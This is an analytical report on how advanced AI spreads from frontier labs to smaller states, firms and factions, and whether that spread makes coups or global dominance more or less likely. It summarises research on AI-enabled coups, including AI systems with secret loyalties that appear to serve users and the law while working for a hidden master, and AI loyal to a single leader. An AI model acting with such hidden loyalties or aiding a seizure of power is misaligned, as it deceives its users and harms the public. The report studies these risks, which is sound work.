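# The spread of advanced AI to smaller states, firms and factions, and the risk of concentrated power

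## The question and the terms it needs

AI diffusion is the spread of a given level of AI capability from the few developers who reach it first to other companies, governments and groups. So far it has been quick. Abilities that only one or two companies could offer have appeared within months in models that anyone can download. People who study AI and political power disagree about the consequences. Some expect cheap and copied AI to keep giving many groups access to systems as good as the previous year's best, which would prevent any single company or government from gaining a decisive advantage. Others think the best systems improve faster than anyone can copy them, so the leaders' advantage grows even as everyone else's AI gets better.

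*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a recurring survey by Firefox's developer Mozilla, puts the catch-up view bluntly, saying that open models have caught up on capability and price. Its figures still show a small gap, with the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a common index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla adds that the gap resets with every release cycle, so followers keep reaching a level the leaders have already passed. The pull-away view owes much to Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to do AI research would let a leading project speed up its own progress. A delay of a few months before outsiders get the same model could then mean an enormous difference in what each side can do.

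Both views can be right at once. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models what happens as developers learn to get more out of the same computing power. Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper, so actors with smaller budgets can reach that standard (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys a better model than before, so the biggest spenders advance too (the performance effect). In the paper's illustration, a large investor reaches a capability first and an actor with a moderate budget reaches it later. The follower catches up on that capability, but the leader is still ahead when the two are compared on the same day.

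The dispute therefore contains two questions that people often treat as one: whether the gap between leaders and followers closes, and whether a closed or an open gap makes it more likely that somebody seizes power. Answering the first, factual question does not settle the second, political one. The forum essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* assumes that countries such as North Korea, Iran and Russia may never train a frontier model, but warns about what they could do with open models one year behind, especially if they expected a permanent shift in the balance of power. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but worries that restricting access leaves a handful of private companies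 to decide who may work at the frontier.

### Leaders, followers and the distance between them

The *frontier* is the most capable AI in existence at a given time, whether or not it has been released. Outsiders can only test what companies release. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and proprietary models using only public models, and noted that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Such gaps are therefore best read as minimums.

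A *mid-tier actor* is a state, firm or faction that cannot build frontier AI but can obtain and run what was frontier AI some months or years earlier. Singapore is a fair example, as its national AI programme maintains Sea-Lion, a language model for Southeast Asia that is built on other developers' models. According to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the programme moved Sea-Lion from Meta's models to one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had trained that base model on 36 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and the collaboration added 100 billion tokens in the region's languages, or about 0.3% more. Singapore's budget explains why it adapts an existing model instead of training its own from scratch. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, the Singaporean minister Tan (2025) described Sea-Lion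 as one of two models under a programme worth 70 million Singapore dollars, very roughly 50 million US dollars. By comparison, Forethought cites an estimate that the largest single training run would cost over a billion US dollars by the start of 2027.

Cursor, which sells a tool for writing software, is an example of a mid-tier firm. In March 2026 it confirmed that its Composer 2 model started from Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users had spotted traces of Kimi and pressed for an explanation. Cursor said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total training compute and claimed the rest as its own work, so a mid-tier firm may add a good deal to what it copies. Such a firm may also stop being mid-tier suddenly. In August 2026 Cursor (2026) announced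 that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, which gave Cursor access to what it called the largest fleet of AI chips in the world.

The faction is a harder case. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She found that the group had made AI part of its routine operations. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), she describes fighters using it as a general-purpose assistant for whatever questions came up. Former members' recollections are good evidence that the group used AI, but weaker evidence of how much difference it made. Semafor notes that the militants used mostly closed AI, meaning services that run on a company's own machines. Such a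 group has obtained recent AI but cannot run it independently, and the company can close its accounts.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are available for anyone to download, run on their own machines and modify. This falls short of open source in the strict sense, which also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement. For questions of power, control after release matters more. Users can remove the guardrails trained into a downloaded model, as Semafor points out, and the developer cannot take the model back.

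*Distillation* is another way for followers to copy a stronger model. A developer trains a weaker model on the stronger one's outputs, which transfers some of its ability without access to its weights. *Compute*, the computing power needed to train and run AI, is much harder to copy because it consists of chips, buildings and electricity. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. *Effective compute* is the raw quantity multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data, so two actors with the same chips can have quite different amounts of it.

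Two measures of how far a follower is behind the frontier are often confused. The *lag* is the time between the frontier reaching some level of capability and the follower reaching it. The *capability gap* is the difference in what the two can do at the same moment. The research group Epoch AI reports both. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 points on Epoch's index of overall capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

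The gap in capability can grow even when the lag in time stays the same. If the frontier advances at an even pace, the gap is roughly that pace multiplied by the lag. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. A four-month lag therefore produces a gap of 2 points at the slower pace and nearly 5 at the faster one. Epoch measured a larger gap of 8 points, perhaps because the frontier ran ahead of its trend in 2026, or because new models arrive in jumps. If AI progress speeds up further, followers could keep the same lag for years and still fall further behind in what they can do. No index measures how much advantage a given number of points gives in a struggle for power.

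### Control of one country and dominance over all

Stead and Hobbs, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. This definition covers two dangers that are easily confused. A *local seizure* happens when a small group takes lasting control of one country. *Global dominance* means that one actor gains lasting control over all the others, or lasting freedom from anything they could do to it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* stresses the gap between the two, since no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. A group that captured one government might therefore still be far from global dominance.

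Forethought is concerned that very rapid AI progress could give one country extreme dominance over the rest, so that a successful coup there would give the plotters effective control of the world. This concern applies to the United States, and possibly to China later. A coup in a country that relies on AI models developed elsewhere might be just as terrible for the people who live there, but it would not give the plotters control beyond that country.

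Diffusion may make world domination less likely but local seizures of power more likely. An actor needs a lead over everyone else to dominate the world, and each extra rival close behind makes that lead harder to get and keep. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* also links faster and wider diffusion to more actors catching up, which tends to leave more of them holding power later. To seize power locally, a *power-seeker* (a person or group that would take power beyond lawful limits if it had the means) needs an advantage over only one country's army, courts and opposition. If the means spread across a hundred countries, more power-seekers will have them.

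But people who would resist a seizure of power can use AI too. Forethought argues that if everyone had access to the capabilities that help with taking power, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because other actors could keep it in check. The risk therefore depends heavily on who gets the AI within each country. Suppose a president's office and security services acquire last year's frontier models while parliament, the courts and the press do not. AI has then spread to another country, but power within that country has become more concentrated. A chart of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier would show the spread but not the concentration.

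### Why AI bears on power at all

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to obey them. Hannah Arendt argued in "On Violence", written during the Vietnam War, that even a totalitarian ruler whose chief instrument is torture needs secret police and informers. The one thing she thought could change this was "the development of robot soldiers". In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz reconsidered the passage in light of drones and added that no tyrant is fully independent, because someone still has to build, program and maintain the machines. But programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than people who must arrest and kill dissenters.

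Davidson and colleagues extend the argument from soldiers to civil servants and workers. Governments need civil servants to act and economies need workers to produce, which spreads power through a society even if its ruler doesn't want it to. Workers can strike, for example, though a strike works only while the employer needs them. Davidson and colleagues also argue that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Stead and Hobbs add that leaders depend on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who could remove them but whom loyal AI systems might make dispensable.

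An *AI-enabled coup* is a seizure of control over a state by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. Forethought sets out three risk factors:

- **AI loyal to an institution's leaders.** A head of state, general or chief executive could replace staff who might refuse an order with AI systems that obey that one person.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone, most likely an executive at a leading AI company, could build systems that appear to serve their users and the law while working for a hidden master.
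- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

Diffusion most directly affects exclusive access, since a capability that many hold is no longer exclusive. It protects much less against openly loyal AI. Forethought has in mind systems that surpass top human experts, but once such systems had spread, a government could automate its own ministries and armed forces with any AI good enough to do the work of the people it wanted to stop depending on, even if that AI was not the best in the world. The routes from there to a coup differ considerably for states, firms and factions.

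### Three stages

How much this matters depends on how far AI has advanced, which this report divides into three stages. In the *assistance stage*, AI helps people do their work. Plotters can plan, write propaganda and probe computer networks faster than before, but they still need soldiers and officials to cooperate. In the *research stage*, AI does most of the work of improving AI. Frontier AI may improve faster, so a lag of a few months may mean a far larger capability gap than it does now, although people still carry the weapons and run the ministries. In the *automation stage*, AI and robots do most cognitive and military work, so soldiers and officials are much less able to stop a plot by refusing to take part.

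The stages are unlikely to arrive in this order. An army could buy autonomous weapons before AI takes over AI research, and a country could automate its government with models developed elsewhere. The later stages might also change less than expected. 80,000 Hours grants that the feedback from AI improving AI may turn out weak, in which case no developer would gain and hold a large lead. Separating the stages is useful mainly because an argument that is sound in one can fail in another. Juelich's findings about Boko Haram, for instance, come entirely from the assistance stage and are weak evidence about a world in which an insurgency, or the state fighting it, could fight without recruits.

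In late 2026 AI was between the assistance stage and the research stage. Mozilla's survey, drawing on data from the evaluation group METR, reported that the best closed models in September could do tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, and that open models were about four months behind. AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies, but people still directed it. The automation stage had not begun. Governments, armies and most workplaces still relied on people, who could refuse to cooperate.

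## Falling costs, and whether followers ever catch up

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* derives the access effect and the performance effect from a very small model. Pilz, Heim and Brown write performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money invested, f_h is how chips convert dollars into computations, and f_a is how algorithms convert computations into performance. Both conversions improve every year, which lowers the investment needed for a given performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given investment buys (the performance effect). Their example of the access effect is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

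When Pilz, Heim and Brown illustrate how followers reach an ability after the leader has moved on, they assume that each investor's spending stays constant and that all investors share every improvement in efficiency. They then relax both assumptions. In reality, the leaders keep spending more, which widens their advantage. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

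A ceiling on performance, by contrast, lets followers catch up. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so even the biggest spender has little left to gain there. Whether followers catch up on the abilities that matter for power therefore depends partly on whether those abilities have a ceiling. Pilz, Heim and Brown drew their curves only as illustrations and made no claim about how steep they are.

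### How fast the price falls

An actor that can't train a frontier model may still be able to run one, so for most mid-tier actors the price of running models matters more than the price of training them. Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching given scores on six benchmarks over about three years and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's much smaller Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12. Epoch cautioned that the steepest falls were the most recent and might not last.

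Price per token makes newer models look cheaper than they are, because many of them write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. They found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can host and which should therefore sell near cost, and divided out the falling price of hardware. This left a decline of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure of 3.22, with a wide 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and objects that the estimate rests on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period.

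The price of the newest abilities falls fastest. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. But the total cost of running a benchmark on each new model stayed flat or rose, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. The savings went into better answers, which is the performance effect again.

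More recent data suggest a much slower fall in prices. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores for the period from January 2025 to July 2026. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. The price of any one model hardly changed, and the whole fall came from more capable models arriving on the market. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task fell.

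Some of the disagreement probably comes from method. Zhu's index covers the models on sale in general, while Epoch's and Gundlach's figures follow the cheapest model that reaches a certain score. When Gundlach's team included models that were not the best value, the fall was only about half as large. Some of the disagreement may also reflect a real slowdown. A follower waiting for the price of a fixed level of quality to fall tenfold would wait about four and a half years at Zhu's rate, but only 12 to 17 months at the rates in *The Price of Progress*.

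An example from July 2026 shows why "the same quality" is hard to define. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the price of GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) concludes that abilities that were flagship-class 2 to 12 months ago now cost about 20% of the flagship price. Across the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both models, however, Luna did better on 9 and worse on 14. On a test of recalling details from very long texts, it scored 41% against GPT-5.5's 82%, so buyers who need that kind of recall can't yet get it at the lower price.

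Followers can also avoid paying per token by running a model on their own machine. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Epoch noted that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. Epoch's *Open-weight models* page, whose listing runs to late October 2026, has newer results for open models in general but none for consumer cards, so the estimate of 6 to 12 months is more than a year old.

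Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded from it that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. That seems about right for one person asking questions at a desk. It is less convincing for an organisation that wants to replace thousands of employees with AI, because one graphics card can do only a small amount of AI work at a time. Pilz, Heim and Brown make a similar point about defence: large investors could still run more copies, or faster ones, after everyone has reached the same ceiling on capability.

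### Why the gap in loss closes while the lag grows

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, asked what happens to a developer whose budget never grows while the leader's grows exponentially. They measured performance by *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. Loss falls with effective compute C along a well-studied curve:

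L = A·C^(−α) + L0

L0 is about 1.7, a floor no model can get below because language is partly unpredictable. The paper uses A = 1070 and α = 0.155, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor.

Leader and follower both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, and both developers benefit from both. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year with no increase in spending. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year, a figure that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson get by dividing the historical fivefold growth in training compute by the 1.4-fold gain in hardware. Its effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. After t years the gap in loss is:

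ΔL = A·C0^(−α) × [3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt)]

Both terms in the brackets shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually close. At first it widens. The follower's remaining loss falls by 19% a year and the leader's by 34%, and since they start level, the leader pulls away. But after a few years the leader has so little loss left that 34% of it is a smaller amount than 19% of the follower's. The gap is widest when the two yearly amounts are equal, and setting the derivative to zero gives the date:

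t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α · ln 3.57) = ln(1.93) / (0.155 × 1.27) ≈ 3.3 years

This formula doesn't include the starting budget. It counts time from when the follower's budget was last enough to build the best model in the world, which for $1,000 was 2017, according to the paper. For a budget of $25,000 to $50,000, which is what GPT-2 cost in 2019, the peak fell in the early to middle 2020s.

The lag in time never stops growing, even as the loss gap closes. This is the report's own calculation and does not appear in the paper. The follower reaches the leader's year-t compute in year s, where 3.92^s = 14^t, so s = t × ln 14 / ln 3.92 = 1.93t. The follower therefore matches the leader's year-1 compute in year 1.93, about 11 months later, and the leader's year-10 compute in year 19.3, more than nine years later. The lag grows by 0.93 years for every year that passes. The table applies the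 paper's formula and values (own calculation).

| Year | Leader's budget (follower: $1,000) | Gap in loss | Follower's remaining loss as a multiple of the leader's | Year the follower reaches the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.123 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.202 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.185 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.088 | 7.2 | 19.3 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.012 | 52 | 38.6 |

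The scenario in the last row could not happen, since $113 trillion is roughly what the whole world produces in a year. If the leader's spending stopped growing, the lag would stop growing too. The loss gap would hardly change, because by then extra compute would barely lower the leader's loss.

The pattern holds even though the exact numbers depend on uncertain inputs. The 2.8-fold rate for algorithms is close to an estimate that the compute needed for fixed performance halves every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives that estimate a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to yearly growth of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Epoch AI has since estimated about sixfold. Across the interval, the multiplier of 1.93 ranges from 1.6 to 2.4, and the peak comes at between 2.3 and 4.4 years. The assumed growth in spending looks reasonable, since Epoch AI's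 *Our latest work* page reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those totals cover much more than one training run, however. The exponent α matters more. With an older scaling law in which α is 0.057, the paper puts the peak at about ten years.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson offer one way to judge how much a gap of 0.2 in loss matters. They ask how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. With a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and about 220 in year 20, which is still only a long paragraph.

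They also applied the formula to a user who only wants to run models. They assume that when running costs fall tenfold, a user with a fixed budget can run a model ten times larger, which takes 100 times the compute to train. They take prices to fall ninefold a year, the slowest of Epoch's estimates. The user's effective compute then rises about 227-fold a year (9² × 2.8) while the leader's rises 14-fold, so the user soon catches up and can run the best model available.

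By the same formula, any fall in price faster than about 2.2-fold a year would be enough (own calculation). The rates in *The Price of Progress* are well above this. Zhu's 1.7-fold rate is below it, so if prices keep falling that slowly, even someone who only runs models will fall further behind each year. The formula also holds only if somebody makes a model of the leader's quality available.

The evidence is similarly mixed. Among models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, the best score on a broad knowledge test quickly approached the best score overall. Among models of a fixed size, a comparison closer to what the training formula describes, the gap to the best overall score looked constant or growing, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson call the data inconclusive. By their figures, someone who spends $1,000 on training in 2027 gets the effective compute that the leader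 had in early 2022. Someone who spends $2,500 on a graphics card and downloads a model gets something much more recent. In practice, the spread of AI depends heavily on people downloading models, which requires other developers to be willing to release what they train.

The formula also assumes that all models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models by trial and error and on text that other models have written, which changes what the models learn as well as how well they learn it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are uncertain whether their result holds for models trained in these ways.

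### When the measure has no ceiling

The derivation depends almost entirely on loss having a floor. In July 2026, the same three researchers and two colleagues returned to the problem in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shows that whether followers catch up can depend on the measure used.

Suppose a measure of performance rises with compute toward an upper limit, as test scores out of 100 do. If two developers' compute grows exponentially, at whatever rates, both will get arbitrarily close to that limit, so the gap between their scores will shrink toward zero.

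For measures without an upper limit, the dividing line between a gap that widens and one that closes is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Suppose a measure grows exactly that fast, and the leader has compute b^t·C0 while the follower has a^t·C0, with b larger than a. The first logarithm gives t·log b + log C0 and t·log a + log C0, whose ratio tends to log b / log a. The second logarithm turns that ratio into a difference, so the gap settles at log(log b / log a). With the growth rates from the previous derivation, this is again the logarithm of 1.93, about 0.66.

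A measure converges if and only if it grows more slowly than log log C. Fogelson and colleagues prove this for any smoothly rising measure whose rate of growth relative to log log C eventually moves in only one direction, a mild condition that rules out measures that keep alternating between speeding up and slowing down.

Very little that anyone cares about grows as slowly as log log C, which rises by only 0.26 when compute increases a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 operations. According to Fogelson and colleagues, the general capability index that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built from many benchmark scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rises linearly with log C. On such an index, the leader pulls further ahead every year. In practice, then, the theorem comes close to a rule that followers catch up on measures with a ceiling but rarely on measures without one.

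However, one ability can have measures of both kinds. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. The first checks the work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. She will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, because neither can do better than 100%. The second wants to give the AI the longest job it can finish reliably enough, so he will always prefer the bigger model.

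Some arithmetic shows how both can be right. Suppose a task has n steps and the AI fails each one with probability ε. The longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. That is 69 steps for a follower that fails 1% of steps, and 693 for a leader that fails 0.1%. On a single step, the follower succeeds 99% of the time and the leader 99.9%, a difference few users would pay much for. On the 693-step task, the leader succeeds half the time and the follower about once in a thousand attempts.

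Errors are roughly proportional to remaining loss, so the fourth column of the table above also gives the ratio of the follower's mistakes to the leader's. In year 10 the gap in loss is less than half its peak, but the follower makes about seven times as many mistakes as the leader and can complete tasks only a seventh as long.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with data from METR, which measures AI by how long the tasks it can do would take a skilled person. Their leader starts at GPT-4's level in March 2023, and the length of task it can do doubles every seven months. Their follower goes through the same stages at 0.55 times the speed, which matches the 1.93 above except for slightly different growth rates. The next table shows the results of their published formulas for particular years (own calculation), with a month of work counted as 167 hours. Each cell gives the leader first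 and the follower second.

| Years after March 2023 | Length of task done half the time | Success on a one-hour task | Success on a one-month task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 minutes / 22 minutes | 51% / 29% | about 1% / under 1% |
| 5 | 37 hours / 2.6 hours | 96% / 69% | 22% / 3% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours / 67 hours | over 99% / 97% | 98% / 31% |

The gap between leader and follower on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points between the third and fourth years, then almost disappears, but on one-month tasks it is still 67 points in year 10. The tasks the leader can handle go from three times as long as the follower's to more than two hundred times as long. Fogelson and colleagues call their curves stylised estimates rather than forecasts, and the real frontier has moved a little faster. Their formulas give a task length of about 6 hours for September 2026, while METR's data put the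 best closed models at 8 to 12 hours.

The right measure depends on what someone wants the AI for. In chess, the best engines keep improving, and a bigger computer still beats a smaller one. But any cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so if the goal is to beat people, the followers caught up long ago.

Much of politics may also require only a fixed level of ability. If an AI only has to do a censor's job, or get past a security system that people designed and nobody updates, that level is enough, and the ability will spread to actors with small budgets. If the opponent also has AI and keeps improving it, last year's level may not be enough. This roughly matches the difference between a local seizure of power and global dominance, since only global dominance requires staying ahead of rivals with their own frontier AI. The later section on smaller actors discusses which of the abilities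 useful for taking power have such a threshold.

### Rank, secrets and the wait

Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't handle contests that reward only rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever system scores highest, the leader wins every time, however small its lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite algorithmic trading, where a tiny speed advantage takes the profit, and lawsuits, where the aim is to beat the other side's argument. War can be like this too. In such contests, the same side may keep winning even as the two sides converge on every test of ability.

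A small lead matters less when luck affects the result, because a nearly equal follower then wins nearly half the time. An advantage that is shrinking toward zero may still decide a race between two algorithms to place the same trade, but it matters much less in something as unpredictable as a military campaign.

Another limit is that the derivations assume everyone gets the same improvements in algorithms, but companies have stopped publishing theirs. Pilz, Heim and Brown observe that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 and revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, so new methods spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) finds that private techniques matter less at the frontier than one might expect. They matter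 more for small, cheap models, where private and shared techniques contribute about equally to efficiency gains.

That should worry followers, because they need small, cheap models. Fogelson and colleagues reply that the follower still converges with the leader on measures that have a ceiling, as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. This is true in the very long run, but convergence takes longer when shared progress slows.

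For questions of power, the most important limit may be how long followers take to catch up. On every measure where followers start level with the leaders and eventually converge, the gap grows first. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson call this period a "governance window", when a few large developers have abilities that others lack and regulators have only a few organisations to watch. They add that it also lets small groups accumulate power and influence. A coup takes days or weeks, so a proof that the gap will close in the 2030s does not protect against someone who acts while it is widest. An early lead could also last for reasons unrelated to compute, if whoever holds it uses the time to change the law, buy up rivals or keep chips from them.

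### Improvements that only pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important algorithmic improvements help large developers more than small ones. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements from a small modern language model, one at a time and then together. Combined, the improvements accounted for less than a factor of 10. Even after adding other innovations from the literature, the researchers could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scales.

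Most of the missing progress came from changes whose benefit grows with compute. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older network that reads text one step at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The other large change was a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute.

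Their largest test model had about 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the result depends on extrapolating the curves a very long way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* considers the same possibility but leaves it open, because testing it properly would require direct evidence of how much capability improves at very different compute budgets.

If the finding holds, the follower does noticeably worse than in the earlier derivation. A factor of 100 over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. If the follower's algorithms improve at that rate while the leader's improve 2.8-fold a year, the peak gap in loss nearly doubles, from 0.20 to 0.37, and comes a year later. The follower reaches the leader's year-t compute in year 3.6t instead of 1.93t (own calculations). The two still converge on measures with a ceiling, as Fogelson and colleagues point out, because the change acts like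 faster growth in the leader's spending.

Josephson (2025) came to a similar view from separate experiments in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* Three improvements that work at any size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain on a model of 165 million parameters, while the gains that appear only at large scale can be 10- to 50-fold or more. Some of the improvements that depend on scale look useless in small tests. Multi-query attention, a way to save memory, had little visible benefit when it appeared in 2019 and became important only as models grew. A developer with few chips might try such an idea, see no benefit and drop it.

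Tom Davidson, whose work on AI-enabled coups the first section described, disagrees with part of this. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress in algorithms hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford full-scale runs. Josephson answers that what leading companies call a small experiment may use hundreds of top chips, far more than an independent researcher can get. Both could be right, in which case followers would still be at a disadvantage in discovering new methods.

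Followers can use methods that others have discovered. DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American export controls, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million on more powerful chips. According to Josephson, the techniques that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, so a developer needs a lot of compute to benefit from them in training, though less than the leaders have. But DeepSeek released V3's weights, so anyone who downloads them benefits from those techniques without training anything.

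## Open weights and distillation: how capabilities are copied

The companies that release the best open-weight models have far less compute than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could keep up. It could invent better methods, reproduce the leader's methods, or train on the leader's outputs. Each approach narrows the gap only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does, because a method that makes both twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

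### Better methods, invented or borrowed

A company with few chips has good reason to look for methods that use fewer of them. It can also try an unproven design, because a failed training run costs it much less than it would cost OpenAI. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, may be a recent example. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, includes Moonshot's claim that design changes made its K3 model, released in July 2026, about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Huang Zhenxin, a Moonshot executive, added that with a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), 20 trillion tokens are as useful as 40 trillion would otherwise be.

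Those are the company's own figures. Even if they are right, the advantage may not last, because Moonshot had described one of the main changes in a March technical report that anyone at OpenAI or Google could read. Ho doubts that followers out-invent leaders in general. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and the leaders can run more of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. The biggest efficiency gains may also appear only at large scale, as the previous section described, so the leaders are probably better placed to invent.

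Reproducing a method is easier than inventing it, partly because the follower already knows that it works. Ho's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a standard measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and by Ho's rough estimate it needed half the compute. Several companies also had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

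Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that open models are matching closed ones faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning when a closed model introduced a new way of working, and measure how long an open model took to match that closed model on tests typical of the era. For reasoning, this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to an update of DeepSeek's R1. For agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

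Three eras are not much evidence for that conclusion, and the latest figure depends on which closed model one picks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and an open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Matching the model that started an era is also easier than matching the best model available by the time an open model catches up.

Ho thinks reproduction helps followers only a little more than leaders. A company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Leaders also learn from others by reading open papers and hiring researchers from smaller organisations. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy the leaders' results.

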